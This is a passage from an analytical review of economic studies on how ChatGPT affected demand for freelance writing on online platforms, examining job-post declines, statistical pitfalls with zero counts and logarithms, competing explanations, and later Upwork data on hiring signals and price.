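They left out translation because tools such as Google Translate had already affected it.

Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, automation-prone posts had fallen by 21 percent relative to manual-intensive ones. A February 2024 version of the paper has the same overall result and also gives declines of 30 percent for writing, 21 percent for software and 10 percent for engineering, though the engineering figure isn't statistically significant.

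The 30 percent is easy to reconstruct. For each field, Demirci and colleagues took the logarithm of the number of posts per week in each country. The averages were:

| Field | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 2.23 | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| Data entry | 2.08 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Video services | 1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 |
| Audio services | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 |

In logarithms, the three manual-intensive fields fell by about 0.13 on average, and writing fell by 0.36 more. Writing therefore fell by about 30 percent relative to those fields (e^(−0.36) ≈ 0.70).

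Posts fell in every field, and data entry fell much more than video or audio. Writing's loss would be 22 percent if measured against data entry alone and 34 percent if measured against video or audio alone. The 30 percent estimate of writing's loss is too low if ChatGPT also replaced some data entry work, and too high if small businesses were cutting back on routine outsourcing for some other reason.

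Three other estimation methods gave a fall in writing posts of between 21 and 32 percent. Automation-prone and manual-intensive posts moved in parallel before ChatGPT's release, and a test that set the release date a year earlier found no significant effect. These estimates cover fixed-price jobs, which make up about 80 percent of posts. Among hourly jobs, automation-prone posts fell by about 14 percent, a result that is only marginally significant.

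The fall in posts probably isn't due to clients who stopped advertising and went back to writers they knew. The count includes jobs that clients offer directly to one freelancer on this platform, which make up about 28 percent of all posts. But if clients started hiring their regular writers off the platform, those jobs would still look like lost demand.

The regression has tens of thousands of observations because it splits each field by country and week, but it compares writing with only three other fields, so a separate shock to writing that winter would look just like an effect of ChatGPT. To find a more direct link, Demirci and colleagues used Google Trends to measure how often people searched for ChatGPT together with the name of a field, as in "ChatGPT writing" or "ChatGPT data entry." Posts fell by 8 percent for each standard deviation increase in the search index, or about 20 points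 on Google's 100-point scale. Searches pairing ChatGPT with writing rose most, and those for the manual-intensive fields stayed near zero.

The search test makes it more likely that ChatGPT caused the fall in writing posts, but it covers only six fields and works less well for those other than writing. People searched for ChatGPT together with engineering more often than with software, yet in the main estimate software posts fell about twice as much as engineering posts.

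### The posts that remained

Demirci and colleagues also report that the remaining automation-prone jobs attracted more competition, were more complex and offered higher pay. The February 2024 version shows how large these changes were. It compares employers who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release with their own earlier posts:

- Bids per post rose by 8.6 percent.
- The maximum budget rose by 5.7 percent, or about $13 on an average of $222.
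- The number of skill tags per post, their measure of complexity, rose by 2.2 percent, which is one extra tag for every ten posts.

These changes are consistent with clients using ChatGPT to do the simplest jobs themselves. However, the changes are small and cover all automation-prone fields together. Software posts outnumbered writing posts by about four to one, so the figures may mostly reflect programming. The budgets are what clients offered, which can differ from what freelancers earned. The comparison also excludes clients who stopped posting altogether, who may well be the most likely to have replaced a writer.

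The data also cannot show which kinds of writing lost buyers, because the analysis treats writing as one field. The most common tags in that field include article writing, copywriting, ghostwriting, technical writing and blogs.

### Sorting posts by kind of text

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided the market much more finely. They sorted more than 3 million job posts from a US-based platform, also unnamed, into 116 clusters by the skills required.

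The researchers first turned each post's tags into a phrase, such as "Expert in ghostwriting, writing, ebook, creative writing, english." They used a language model to convert each phrase into a list of 384 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then compressed these lists and used a second algorithm to identify each dense group of posts as a cluster.

Comparing tags by meaning helps when the platform renames them, as it sometimes does. For example, "news writing style" disappeared after 2022, while "news writing" remained. A method that relies on which tags appear together, like the one Demirci and colleagues used, could treat these as different skills, so the change of name would look like a change in demand.

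The researchers then gave each cluster one of three labels:

- Substitutable: a non-expert with a language model can do the job about as well as an expert.
- Complementary: a non-expert can't do it well even with a model, but an expert with a model can do it in half the time or less.
- Unaffected: a model gives even an expert only limited help.

The definitions draw on the exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues but also consider who is using the model, which brings them closer to the distinction between substitution and augmentation. In the kettle shop example, the classification depends on whether the owner could produce an acceptable product page without the copywriter.

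Two of the researchers first labeled the clusters independently and settled on 55 labels they were confident about. They used these to refine a prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, until its labels matched 93 percent of the 55. GPT-4o then labeled all 286 original clusters. The researchers read its reasoning, changed the labels they disagreed with, and merged small clusters with similar ones. That left 12 substitutable clusters, nearly all writing or translation, along with 59 complementary and 45 unaffected clusters.

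The 93 percent figure is inflated because the researchers adjusted the prompt using the same 55 clusters on which they scored it. Hindsight is a bigger concern. They tried to consider only what ChatGPT could do in November 2022, but they did the labeling in 2024, after several studies had reported that writers were losing work. If that knowledge led them to put a borderline cluster in the substitutable group, the estimated effect would be too large.

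### A fall in short jobs

After ChatGPT's release, job posts in substitutable clusters fell by about 24 percent relative to those in unaffected clusters, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 37 percent. The number of posts in complementary clusters as a group didn't change significantly.

Much of that 24 percent gap comes from growth elsewhere on the platform, where unaffected posts rose by 17 percent. Substitutable posts, including those for writing and translation, fell outright by about 11 percent (1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89). Teutloff and colleagues put the fall at 7 percent because they subtract 24 from 17, but the 24 percent is relative to the unaffected posts, so the two changes have to be multiplied.

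The size of the fall depended on how long the client expected the job to take. The outright changes below combine the effect on substitutable clusters with the general growth in posts of the same length:

| Expected length of job | Relative to unaffected clusters | Outright |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 3 weeks | −25%\* | −16% |
| 3 to 9 weeks | −13% | no change |
| 9 to 18 weeks | −11% | +7% |
| 18 to 52 weeks | −6% | no change |

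\* The only effect that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Teutloff and colleagues conclude that work shifted from short gigs to longer projects. That conclusion is a bit strong, because each estimate has a wide margin of error and the difference between any two neighboring job lengths could be due to chance. But the loss shrinks with each increase in job length, and only the shortest jobs fell outright.

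The experience level clients asked for made less difference. Posts in substitutable clusters fell by 17 percent for novices, 24 percent for intermediate freelancers and 26 percent for veterans. These estimates are too close to distinguish, but they are consistent with Hui and colleagues' finding that a strong record didn't protect writers.

### "About us" pages, property copy and blogs

Relative to unaffected clusters, posts for "about us" pages fell the most, by 59 percent, followed by real-estate copy, by 52 percent. Blog writing, the largest affected cluster, fell by 20 percent by the same measure. Because the platform was growing, the actual number of posts fell by less, by about half for "about us" pages and about 6 percent for blog writing.

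Some writing clusters showed no statistically significant fall, including fiction, editing and scripts for explainer videos. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that such jobs depend on nuance, creativity or fitting words to pictures. Post-editing could also have replaced some of the editing work lost to ChatGPT, though the study doesn't test this. Demand in these clusters may still have fallen by too little for the study to detect.

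The figures for individual clusters are much less reliable than the average. The most extreme of 71 estimates tend to be exaggerated by chance, so the true fall for "about us" pages is probably smaller than 59 percent. Teutloff and colleagues also warn that some clusters may have been on a different path before ChatGPT came out. Real-estate copy is an obvious candidate, because rising mortgage rates cut US home sales sharply in 2022 and 2023, which left agents with fewer properties to describe. No similar explanation comes to mind for "about us" pages.

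The average counts every cluster equally, whatever its size, so losing half the posts in a small cluster moves it as much as losing half the posts for blogs. The 24 percent is therefore the average loss per cluster, and the total number of posts could have changed by more or less than that.

By contrast, posts for AI-powered chatbots rose by 179 percent and machine learning posts by 24 or 29 percent (the paper gives both figures). Clients were spending money on AI as well as using it to save money, but a copywriter who had lost work writing "about us" pages could not easily switch to these jobs.

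### Fewer jobs or more applicants?

The number of applicants per post in substitutable clusters rose by about 22 percent relative to unaffected ones because there were fewer posts. Teutloff and colleagues found no sign that more freelancers were applying because ChatGPT had made writing easier. The logarithm of the total number of applicants is the sum of the logarithms of posts and of applicants per post. These changed by −0.28 and +0.20, so the total changed by −0.08, with a standard error of about 0.10.

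This partly answers the question Hui and colleagues had to leave open, although the applicants may have changed even if their number didn't. If clients began receiving proposals from people who relied on ChatGPT, some may have given up on hiring. Teutloff and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because clients on the platform can withhold payment for poor work.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (since revised), studied bids and completed contracts as well as job posts. They used 1.6 million posts from September 2021 to August 2023. Their platform had 2,719 skill tags and the one in Demirci and colleagues' study had 2,712, so the two studies probably used the same website. If they did, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

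Liu and colleagues sorted the posts into 1,082 submarkets and matched each skill tag to the most similar occupation in an index of exposure to language models. They counted submarkets that scored above 0.4, about 85 percent of the total, as exposed. The comparison group is therefore small, and the exposed group includes much more than writing. It may also include some of the other study's comparison group, since film and video editors score 0.66 on the index.

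Liu and colleagues read their logarithmic estimates directly as percentages, which overstates the falls. Proper conversion gives these changes relative to less exposed submarkets:

| Outcome | All exposed submarkets | Exposed, not programming | Exposed, programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job posts | −20% | −21% | −18% |
| Bids | −15% | −21% | −8% |
| Bids per job | +15% | +9% | +22% |
| Value of completed contracts | −27% | −29% | −24% |

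The rows don't fit together exactly because Liu and colleagues added 1 to every outcome before taking logarithms, to deal with zeros.

Writing is in the middle column, where bids fell by about as much as posts, so freelancers seem to have left about as fast as jobs disappeared. In programming, bids fell by much less than posts. New arrivals on the platform don't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that existing freelancers used ChatGPT to move into programming, where the average job paid $345, compared with $239 elsewhere.

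Freelancers who depended on exposed submarkets and didn't make this move saw their monthly earnings fall by about a fifth, while those who did had no significant loss. The people who moved mostly had top ratings or a record of earning on the platform, so they might have coped better anyway, and the results don't show how many of them were writers. The results therefore don't establish that an average copywriter could have avoided the loss by learning to code with ChatGPT.

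The timing is some evidence that clients reacted before freelancers did. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of exposed submarkets alone, posts fell about 10 percent immediately after ChatGPT's release and then about 5 percent more each month, compared with the earlier trend. Bids barely changed at first, then fell about 3.5 percent a month. This analysis has no control group, so it also picks up any general decline of the platform, which Demirci and colleagues' averages suggest occurred.

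### Short, standard texts

Clients seem to have stopped posting jobs for short, standard texts first. Most of the evidence comes from Teutloff and colleagues, because the other two studies don't separate kinds of writing. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining posts had slightly larger budgets and listed more skills, which is consistent with this.

An "about us" page is easy for a client to write with ChatGPT because it is a few hundred words long and follows a familiar format. The client already knows the facts, which a freelancer would have to ask for, and can tell whether the result is good enough by reading it. Noy and Zhang's participants handed in nearly unedited ChatGPT output on similarly short, generic tasks. A short story is harder for a client to judge, and an explainer script has to work with a video that someone else is making.

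It is less clear whether writers mainly lost cheap jobs. If they had, the average value of the remaining work should have risen. In Demirci and colleagues' data, budgets rose by 5.7 percent, but only among clients who kept posting. Teutloff and colleagues describe budgets in substitutable clusters as unchanged, although they estimate a fall of about 12 percent, which narrowly misses statistical significance. In Liu and colleagues' data, the value of contracts fell by more than the number of posts. That estimate is imprecise, and it is sensitive to how the researchers treat zeros because many submarkets complete no contracts in some months. It is unclear from these results whether losing short jobs cost writers a small or a large share of their income.

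A missing post also doesn't prove that ChatGPT wrote the text. Some clients may have gone without the page, and others may have added it to a longer contract with one writer. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, jobs of up to three weeks made up about half of substitutable posts, so a 16 percent fall in them removed about 8 percent of the total, while growth in longer jobs added less than 1 percent. But one long contract can cover many pages, so even that small increase could include many jobs that clients would once have posted separately.

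## Why one study finds a 2 percent fall and another 30 percent

Hui and colleagues report that writers got 2 percent fewer jobs in the five months after ChatGPT's release. Demirci and colleagues report that clients posted 30 percent fewer writing jobs over eight months. The studies disagree much less than these numbers suggest, because the 2 percent isn't really a percentage and the studies count different things, cover different periods and compare writers with different groups.

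### Jobs per freelancer and posts per platform

A post becomes a freelancer's job only if the client hires someone, so

jobs per freelancer = posts × share of posts that lead to a hire ÷ number of freelancers

Suppose clients post 1,000 writing jobs a month and hire for 250 of them, and the platform has 500 writers. The average writer gets half a job a month. If posts fall by 20 percent and clients still hire for a quarter of them, the average falls by 20 percent. But if the missing posts came mostly from clients who were only testing the market, clients might still hire for 240 of the remaining 800, and writers would get only 4 percent fewer jobs. There is some evidence against this, because Liu and colleagues found that the value of completed contracts fell by more than the number of posts.

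The number of freelancers also matters. In the exposed submarkets outside programming that Liu and colleagues studied, the market shrank by a fifth, but bids fell about as much as job posts, so a freelancer who kept bidding there had roughly the same odds of winning a job as before.

Liu and colleagues also measured the effect on the same platform both by submarket and by freelancer. The value of contracts in exposed submarkets fell by 27 percent. Among freelancers who had earned money before ChatGPT, monthly earnings fell by 11.6 percent for those who had bid only in exposed submarkets, relative to those who had bid only elsewhere. The freelancer figure is smaller partly because people can take jobs in other submarkets. It also leaves out people who quit, since the sample contains only the 132,260 freelancers who bid both before and after ChatGPT's release. These freelancers made 60 percent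 of all bids but were only 7 percent of bidders.

Hui and colleagues have a milder version of this problem. Their regression has an average of 15.6 monthly observations per freelancer out of a possible 16, so a writer who stopped working but left her profile open is still counted as having zero jobs. Only people who closed or hid their profiles are missing. The Poisson regression in the paper's appendix implies that writers in the sample lost 14 percent of their jobs. For the total loss to reach 30 percent, the missing writers would have to have held about 19 percent of all writing jobs (0.81 × 0.86 ≈ 0.70). That seems too large a share to lose to closed accounts in five months, so they probably explain only a small part of the gap.

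### Percentages from data full of zeros

The largest part of the gap comes from the way Hui and colleagues transformed the number of jobs. Their main text and appendix analyze the same writers over the same months with four methods:

| Method | Coefficient | Fall in jobs if read as a percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithm of jobs plus one | −0.015 | 1.5% |
| Inverse hyperbolic sine | −0.020 | 2% |
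| Negative binomial regression | −0.149 | 14% |
| Poisson regression | −0.154 | 14% |

Negative binomial regression is similar to Poisson regression but allows counts to vary more. Hui and colleagues describe their results as generally robust to the choice of method. The direction is the same across methods, but the size varies tenfold.

As a simplified example, suppose that in a typical month 180 of 1,000 writers have two jobs each and the other 820 have none. After ChatGPT's release, 14 of the 180 lose both jobs. The total falls 8 percent, from 360 jobs to 332. If a study takes the inverse hyperbolic sine of each writer's job count, 2 becomes 1.44 and 0 stays 0, so the average falls by 14 × 1.44 / 1,000, or 0.020. A researcher who reads this as a percentage will report a 2 percent fall instead of 8 percent.

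The 820 writers without jobs could not see their job counts fall, but the regression averages over them too. Upwork has many freelancers without jobs. The negative binomial regression uses only 65 percent of the observations, probably because it has to drop freelancers who never got a job during the period.

The transformation also gives little weight to losses among busy writers. Going from one job to none lowers a writer's transformed number by 0.88, while going from ten to nine lowers it by about 0.1. Busy writers on Upwork lost jobs too, which is why the two margins in the paper imply a total fall of 11 to 14 percent rather than 8 percent. Hui and colleagues don't give this total themselves.

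In *Logs with zeros?*, the economists Jiafeng Chen and Jonathan Roth found 11 papers published in the *American Economic Review* since 2018 that interpreted the size of an estimate made with the inverse hyperbolic sine. Ten of them made this mistake, treating the estimate as a percentage. When Chen and Roth multiplied the original outcomes by 100, as if converting dollars to cents, the estimate changed by more than 100 percent in half the papers they replicated.

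Chen and Roth also prove that no better transformation exists, because when an outcome can be zero, no measure can average the effects on individuals, stay the same when the units change, and be calculated from the data. A writer who goes from no jobs to one has no percentage change, so a method that averages individual changes has to assign her a value. For researchers who want a percentage, they suggest dividing the change in the average by the average, which Poisson regression can often do. The result describes the total amount of work, not the experience of a typical writer, who had no new job in most months even before ChatGPT.

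Treating the estimate as a percentage can affect practical conclusions. Hui and colleagues multiplied their estimated 5.2 percent fall in earnings by Upwork's 2023 revenue of $689 million and concluded that the company could lose about $34 million a year if AI could replace every kind of job on the platform. If they had measured earnings in cents, the same data would have given a loss of about $74 million.

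The 14 percent figure has a weakness too, because it depends on an assumption that Hui and colleagues didn't directly check. *Effects of Price Regulations on Service Utilization and Public Insurance Costs* (2025), a study of telehealth laws, notes that Poisson regression needs a "ratio version" of parallel trends, meaning that without the change being studied, both groups would have moved by the same percentage. In the invented example of writers and video editors, assuming both groups would have lost the same number of contracts gave an effect of about 11 percent. If both would have lost the same percentage instead, writers would have had 46.25 contracts without AI, not 47, and the effect would be about 9 percent. Hui and colleagues compared earlier trends only for the transformed outcomes.

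Zeros also affect the results of Demirci and colleagues, who counted posts by field, country and week and recorded a zero when there were no posts. In engineering, 48 percent of these counts were zero before ChatGPT's release and about 55 percent afterward. Their main method gives a 10 percent fall in engineering posts, while negative binomial regression gives 21 percent.

The estimate for writing is more robust because it doesn't depend on logarithms. Writing's share of all posts fell from 10.0 to 7.9 percent, while the combined share of data entry, video and audio rose from 12.4 to 13.6 percent. Writing therefore fell by about 29 percent relative to those fields.

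### Relative and outright falls

Both studies of job posts report losses relative to other work, which can differ a lot from the change a writer would see on the site. Teutloff and colleagues found a relative fall of 24 percent, but the outright fall was only about 11 percent because the platform they studied was growing. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, the comparison fields shrank by about 12 percent, so a 30 percent relative fall in writing posts meant an outright fall of roughly 39 percent.

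The two platforms therefore had similar falls relative to the comparison fields but very different total falls. The relative fall is the better estimate of ChatGPT's effect if writing would otherwise have followed the same trend as the comparison fields. The total fall matters more to a freelancer deciding whether to stay on the platform.

Summaries often leave out what a percentage measures. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that freelance writers' job postings were "down 30.37 percent," which sounds like an outright fall. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues gives the decrease in demand for substitutable skills as 20 to 50 percent. The same range appears in the abstract of the paper by Teutloff and colleagues, where it refers to individual kinds of work rather than the 24 percent average.

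### Five months or eight

The studies also cover different periods. If clients were still learning to use ChatGPT, a study covering eight months would find a larger average loss than one covering five.

Liu and colleagues estimated that posts in exposed submarkets dropped 10 percent at once and about 5 percent more each month. On that path, the average fall is 18 percent over five months and 24 percent over eight. Some of the growing loss may be a general decline of the platform. Demirci and colleagues saw a similar pattern after the release of image generators, when the fall in image-related posts was about 13 percent measured up to November 2022 and 17 percent up to July 2023. They attribute the larger fall to gradual adoption.

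If writers' losses on Upwork grew at the pace that Liu and colleagues found, the 14 percent fall over five months would reach about 19 percent after eight. Demirci and colleagues' four methods give falls of 21 to 32 percent for writing. The remaining gap could easily be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the Upwork figure runs from about 4 to 24 percent even before the figure is extended to eight months. The gap could also come from differences between the platforms or from the choice of comparison group.

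### Other explanations for the fall

The studies' agreement doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the fall, because they could share the same errors. Most of the other explanations would make the loss look too large. The main exception is that AI may also have affected the comparison groups, which could make the loss look too small.

Many businesses moved online in 2020 and 2021 and needed web pages and product descriptions. If demand for writing rose more than demand for other work in those years, its return to normal would look like an effect of ChatGPT. None of the studies compares demand with its level before the pandemic, so they can't measure that rise directly.

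The main reply is that writing and the comparison fields moved together until November 2022. Three studies also repeated their analysis with a false release date and found no significant effect. Liu and colleagues used November 30, 2021, and Teutloff and colleagues used May 30, 2022. Demirci and colleagues used November 2021 and estimated a fall of about 7 percent in posts for writing, software and engineering combined. This isn't statistically significant, but it is almost a third of their main estimate of 21 percent. If it reflected a real decline that continued at the same rate, ChatGPT's effect on those fields would be a fall of about 15 percent.

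Higher interest rates could make ChatGPT's effect look larger than it was. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and companies under pressure often cut marketing first. This would exaggerate the effect if writing depends more on marketing budgets than the comparison work does. Teutloff and colleagues reply that the groups followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release, so it is unclear why the business cycle would affect them differently afterward. But higher rates can take many months to affect spending, so the similar earlier trends don't settle the question.

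Video services provide better evidence against the budget-cut explanation, because clients often buy them for marketing too. In the data of Demirci and colleagues, video job posts barely fell while writing job posts fell sharply. But demand for short online videos may have been growing for unrelated reasons, which would have hidden some of the effect of budget cuts.

A percentage fee charged on every job on a freelance site would affect all fields similarly, and the comparison group would account for it. A flat fee takes a larger share of a small job. A $5 charge adds 25 percent to the cost of a $20 product description but 1 percent to that of a $500 website. A flat fee would therefore reduce short writing jobs most, much as ChatGPT would. Teutloff and colleagues say they can't rule out changes in pricing or marketing, but they found that monthly traffic to the site stayed about constant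 around ChatGPT's release.

If a platform charged freelancers more to apply, they would submit fewer bids, but the number of job posts might not change. Competition for the remaining jobs would then look weaker than if ChatGPT had been the only change.

Estimates also differ because AI may have affected the work that a study uses for comparison. If ChatGPT reduced writing by 30 percent and the comparison work by 10 percent, a study would find a fall of only 22 percent (0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78). If ChatGPT increased the comparison work by 10 percent, the study would find a fall of 36 percent. Hui and colleagues expect that AI reduced their comparison work too, so they call their estimate a lower bound.

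ChatGPT may also have changed demand for the occupations that writers and translators are compared with. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, followed individual freelancers on a platform other than Upwork from May 2022 to October 2023. After ChatGPT's release, web developers there got more work and earned more, while translators got less and earned less. But Demirci and colleagues found a fall in software posts. The regression by Hui and colleagues covers 195 of Upwork's 215 occupations, so its comparison group probably includes programmers. If it does, whether the estimate is too small or too large depends partly on whether Upwork's programmers gained or lost work.

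Displaced writers may also have started bidding for the kinds of work used as a comparison. If they won some of it, the freelancers already doing that work would have had fewer jobs, and the writers' loss would look smaller than it was. This would affect studies of freelancers more than studies of job posts, since clients usually decide what to post before anyone bids.

Demirci and colleagues tried other comparison groups. When they added legal, accounting, marketing and statistical work to the main group, the fall in automation-prone posts changed from 21 to 22 percent. When they instead compared those posts with "local jobs," which a freelancer has to do in person, the fall was 31 percent. ChatGPT can't do most local jobs, so the larger fall could mean that ChatGPT had also reduced some of the data entry, video and audio work in the main comparison group. But local jobs may also have been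 recovering from the pandemic, and they made up only 1 percent of posts.

If clients began paying writers directly instead of through a platform, platform data would overstate the loss of work, but only if this was more common among writers than among other freelancers. This is unlikely to explain the immediate drop in posts for AI-exposed work that Liu and colleagues found, because it is hard to see why so many clients would have switched in the same month. Direct payment could account for more of the gradual decline that followed, especially if writers and clients wanted to avoid fees as prices fell.

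None of these explanations seems likely to account for a fall of 20 to 30 percent on its own, but several small errors in the same direction could explain a good part of it.

### What each design can establish

The grades below rate each study design only as evidence for the claim that ChatGPT reduced the amount of writing clients paid people to do. A design with a low grade may be the best one for another question.

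| Design | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freelancers' work histories (Hui and colleagues; Qiao and colleagues) | Whether people who already sold a service got less work or earned less | Whether clients wanted less or competition grew; what happened to people who closed their accounts | Moderate |
| Posts in broad fields (Demirci and colleagues) | Whether clients advertised less writing relative to other work | Which kinds of writing lost buyers; whether something else hit writing at the same time | Moderate |
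| Posts in detailed clusters (Teutloff and colleagues) | Whether short or standard jobs fell most | What writers earned; the exact loss for any one kind of text | Moderate to strong |
| Posts, bids and contracts together (Liu and colleagues) | Whether clients or freelancers reacted first | The effect on writing alone, because the exposed group is so broad | Moderate for exposed work, weak for writing |
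| Randomized trials (Noy and Zhang; Merali) | How AI changes a person's speed and quality | How much work clients would buy from a faster writer | None |
| Company payment records (*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026)) | Whether firms that spend less on freelancers spend more on AI | Whether the work that disappeared was writing, unless the records identify the service | Strong for substitution in general, weak for writing |

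## Freelance platforms from 2024 to 2026

The estimates for 2022 and 2023 cover at most the first year after ChatGPT's release, when clients were still finding out what it could do. Newer data from Upwork suggest that the fall in writing work has since grown, possibly because models improved and more clients tried them. The data also provide evidence on whether the clients who still hire care as much about a freelancer's skill as they used to.

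### Contracts on Upwork up to March 2026

Siddiq and Zhang collected every searchable Upwork profile in March 2026, about 202,000. They kept the 49,610 freelancers who had started a contract in 2022 and listed a field of work. They then counted each person's contracts in every quarter from January 2021 to March 2026, for a total of 2.26 million contracts.

The study gave each freelancer an exposure score for their field, rather than comparing writers with everyone else. The score is based on the share of tasks that a language model alone could cut to half the time (the E1 label in *GPTs are GPTs*). Translation scores highest, at 0.80. Creative writing scores 0.67, copywriting and blog writing 0.62, editing 0.53 and accounting 0.20. The regression assumes that the effect of ChatGPT grows in proportion to the score, and the results compare the most exposed field with one that scores zero.

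Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, contracts per freelancer in translation, the most exposed field, fell by 7.0 percent relative to an unexposed field. The loss grew over time. It was 9.6 percent in the last four quarters and, because every freelancer appears in every quarter, can be calculated as about 5.9 percent in the first ten. For copywriters, whose exposure score is about three quarters of the translators', the same regression implies falls of 5.4 percent over the whole period and 7.4 percent in the last four quarters.

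These percentages are probably too small, for the same reason as the 2 percent in the study by Hui and colleagues. Siddiq and Zhang took the logarithm of contracts plus one, and 52 percent of their quarterly counts are zero. If every freelancer in the most exposed field lost the same proportion of her contracts and had quarters without contracts as often as the average person in the sample, the estimate of 7.0 percent would mean a loss of at least 15 percent, and the 9.6 percent a loss of at least 21 percent. This conversion is rough, but the 15 percent is close to the 14 percent that a Poisson regression gave for Upwork writers in early 2023.

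The choice of sample matters more here than it did in 2023. Siddiq and Zhang warn that their data exclude people who closed their accounts before March 2026. If Upwork's current rule for hiding inactive profiles applied throughout, the data also exclude anyone who had earned nothing since March 2024. A translator who lost all her clients in 2023 and gave up would be missing, which makes the loss look smaller.

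The sample also excludes newcomers, because everyone in it had a contract in 2022. If people who joined Upwork later won work from established writers, those writers would have lost contracts even if clients bought as much writing as before. Newcomers could have won work more easily in writing than in other fields, since ChatGPT makes it easier to offer writing services.

The comparison fields may also have lost work to AI, in which case the gap between them and writing understates what writers lost. The exposure score considers only language models, so graphic design scores zero and illustration 0.05, but Hui and colleagues found that image generators had reduced designers' work by 2023. Software development also scores only 0.05, although other researchers found a fall in software job posts.

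The standard errors are calculated as if the 49,610 freelancers were independent observations, but the scores vary only across 102 fields. The margin of error around the 7.0 percent is therefore wider than reported. Before ChatGPT's release, the gap between more and less exposed fields fluctuated by about a quarter of the size of the later effect, with no significant trend.

### Whether clients still pay for skill

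The main purpose of the study was to find out what predicts hiring. Siddiq and Zhang divided the information on a profile into four blocks:

- Self-presentation: the title, description and skill tags that the freelancer chose.
- Credentials: education, past employment and portfolio.
- Reputation: earlier contracts, clients' comments, ratings and badges.
- Price: the hourly rate on the profile.

They used a language model to convert the text in the first three blocks into lists of numbers, as Teutloff and colleagues did with skill tags. For each quarter, they then fitted a regression that predicts a freelancer's contracts from her profile. The regression explains about a third of the variation, a share that stayed steady over the five years.

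They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure how much each block contributed to a prediction. They fitted the regression with every possible combination of blocks, 16 in all, and measured how much adding each block changed a freelancer's prediction. Suppose there were only two blocks, skills and price, and the model predicted 2 contracts for a certain writer with neither block, 3 from her skills alone, 2.2 from her price alone and 3.1 from both. Adding skills raises the prediction by 1 if they come first and by 0.9 if they come second, so the value for skills is the average, 0.95. The value for price is 0.15, and the two values add up to 1.1, the difference between 2 and 3.1.

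The table shows how these values changed after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed field, relative to an unexposed one:

| | Whole period | Last four quarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-presentation | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| All three skill blocks | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

Siddiq and Zhang conclude that skill signals became less important and price more important, with the largest changes at the end of the study period. They call this commoditization, meaning that clients increasingly treat freelancers as interchangeable and choose among them by price.

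The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A Shapley value here is the number of contracts that a block adds to or subtracts from a prediction, so a fall of 7.8 percent doesn't mean that clients gave skill 7.8 percent less weight. Siddiq and Zhang point out that the blocks have to add up to predicted demand, so a fall in contracts must show up in at least one of them.

A fall in demand for an occupation would show up in the three skill blocks, because their text reveals what a freelancer does. If clients hired fewer copywriters of every quality, the regression would predict fewer contracts for profiles that mention copywriting, and the value of the skill blocks would fall for copywriters. This could happen even if clients still preferred good copywriters to bad ones as strongly as before. The even split among the three blocks fits this explanation, since titles, job histories and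 past contracts all show a person's occupation.

The rise in the value of price is also ambiguous. Before ChatGPT's release, freelancers with higher rates got more contracts, but this advantage has since shrunk across the whole platform. If writers and translators charge less than average, the value of price would have risen for them without clients' attitudes to price changing more in writing than in other fields.

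A second test comes closer to the question because it compares stronger and weaker freelancers within fields. Siddiq and Zhang split the sample into halves, first by how much the skill blocks raised a person's predicted demand before ChatGPT and then by hourly rate. They tested whether the top half lost more of its advantage in exposed fields than elsewhere:

| Extra loss for the top half | Whole period | Last four quarters |
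| --- | --- | --- |
| By skill signals | −6.2%\* | −10.3%\* |
| By hourly rate | −3.2% | −7.9%\* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level with standard errors by freelancer.

The result for skill has the same weakness as Hui and colleagues' finding that top freelancers lost more. If all freelancers lose the same share of their work, the logarithm of contracts plus one falls further for those who had more contracts. The top half by skill signals started with many more contracts, so this could explain much of the result.

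The result for price is more convincing. The two ways of splitting the sample are almost unrelated, which suggests that the expensive and cheap halves differed less in how busy they were. The hourly rates come from March 2026, but they closely match what the same people earned per hour before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.85). Any writers who cut their rates after losing work would have moved into the cheap half and made it look worse, which would hide a shift towards cheap freelancers rather than create one.

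Chance could still explain these results. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 fields 2,000 times and reran the tests. In the last four quarters, 17 percent of the shuffles gave an effect at least as large as the real one for skill, and 12 percent did for price. Over the whole period, the shares were 35 and 41 percent. The two effects appeared together in 4.4 percent of shuffles over the whole period and 0.5 percent in the last four quarters. Price has probably come to matter more in hiring for exposed work since 2025, but the study doesn't establish by how much, or whether the change is as large for writers as for other exposed freelancers.

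### AI-written applications

Clients may also rely less on what freelancers say about themselves because AI can now write it. Siddiq and Zhang summarize three studies of cover letters. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright found that AI can make employers' judgments less accurate, because it improves weak applicants' letters and narrows the gap between experts and non-experts. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), by Cui, Dias and Ye, examines a cover-letter tool on an online labor platform. The tool led to letters better tailored to the job, but tailoring became a weaker predictor of a client's reply. Galdin and Silbert likewise found, in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), that a customized letter gives applicants less of an advantage than it used to.

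This differs from commoditization, where clients think ChatGPT makes all copywriters equally good and so have no reason to pay more for a better one. A client who can't tell which letters ChatGPT wrote may still want the better copywriter but not know how to find her. The client might pay for a trial article, go back to a familiar writer or choose someone cheap. A reliable test of skill could then restore a skilled writer's premium, whereas under commoditization she can do little to recover it.

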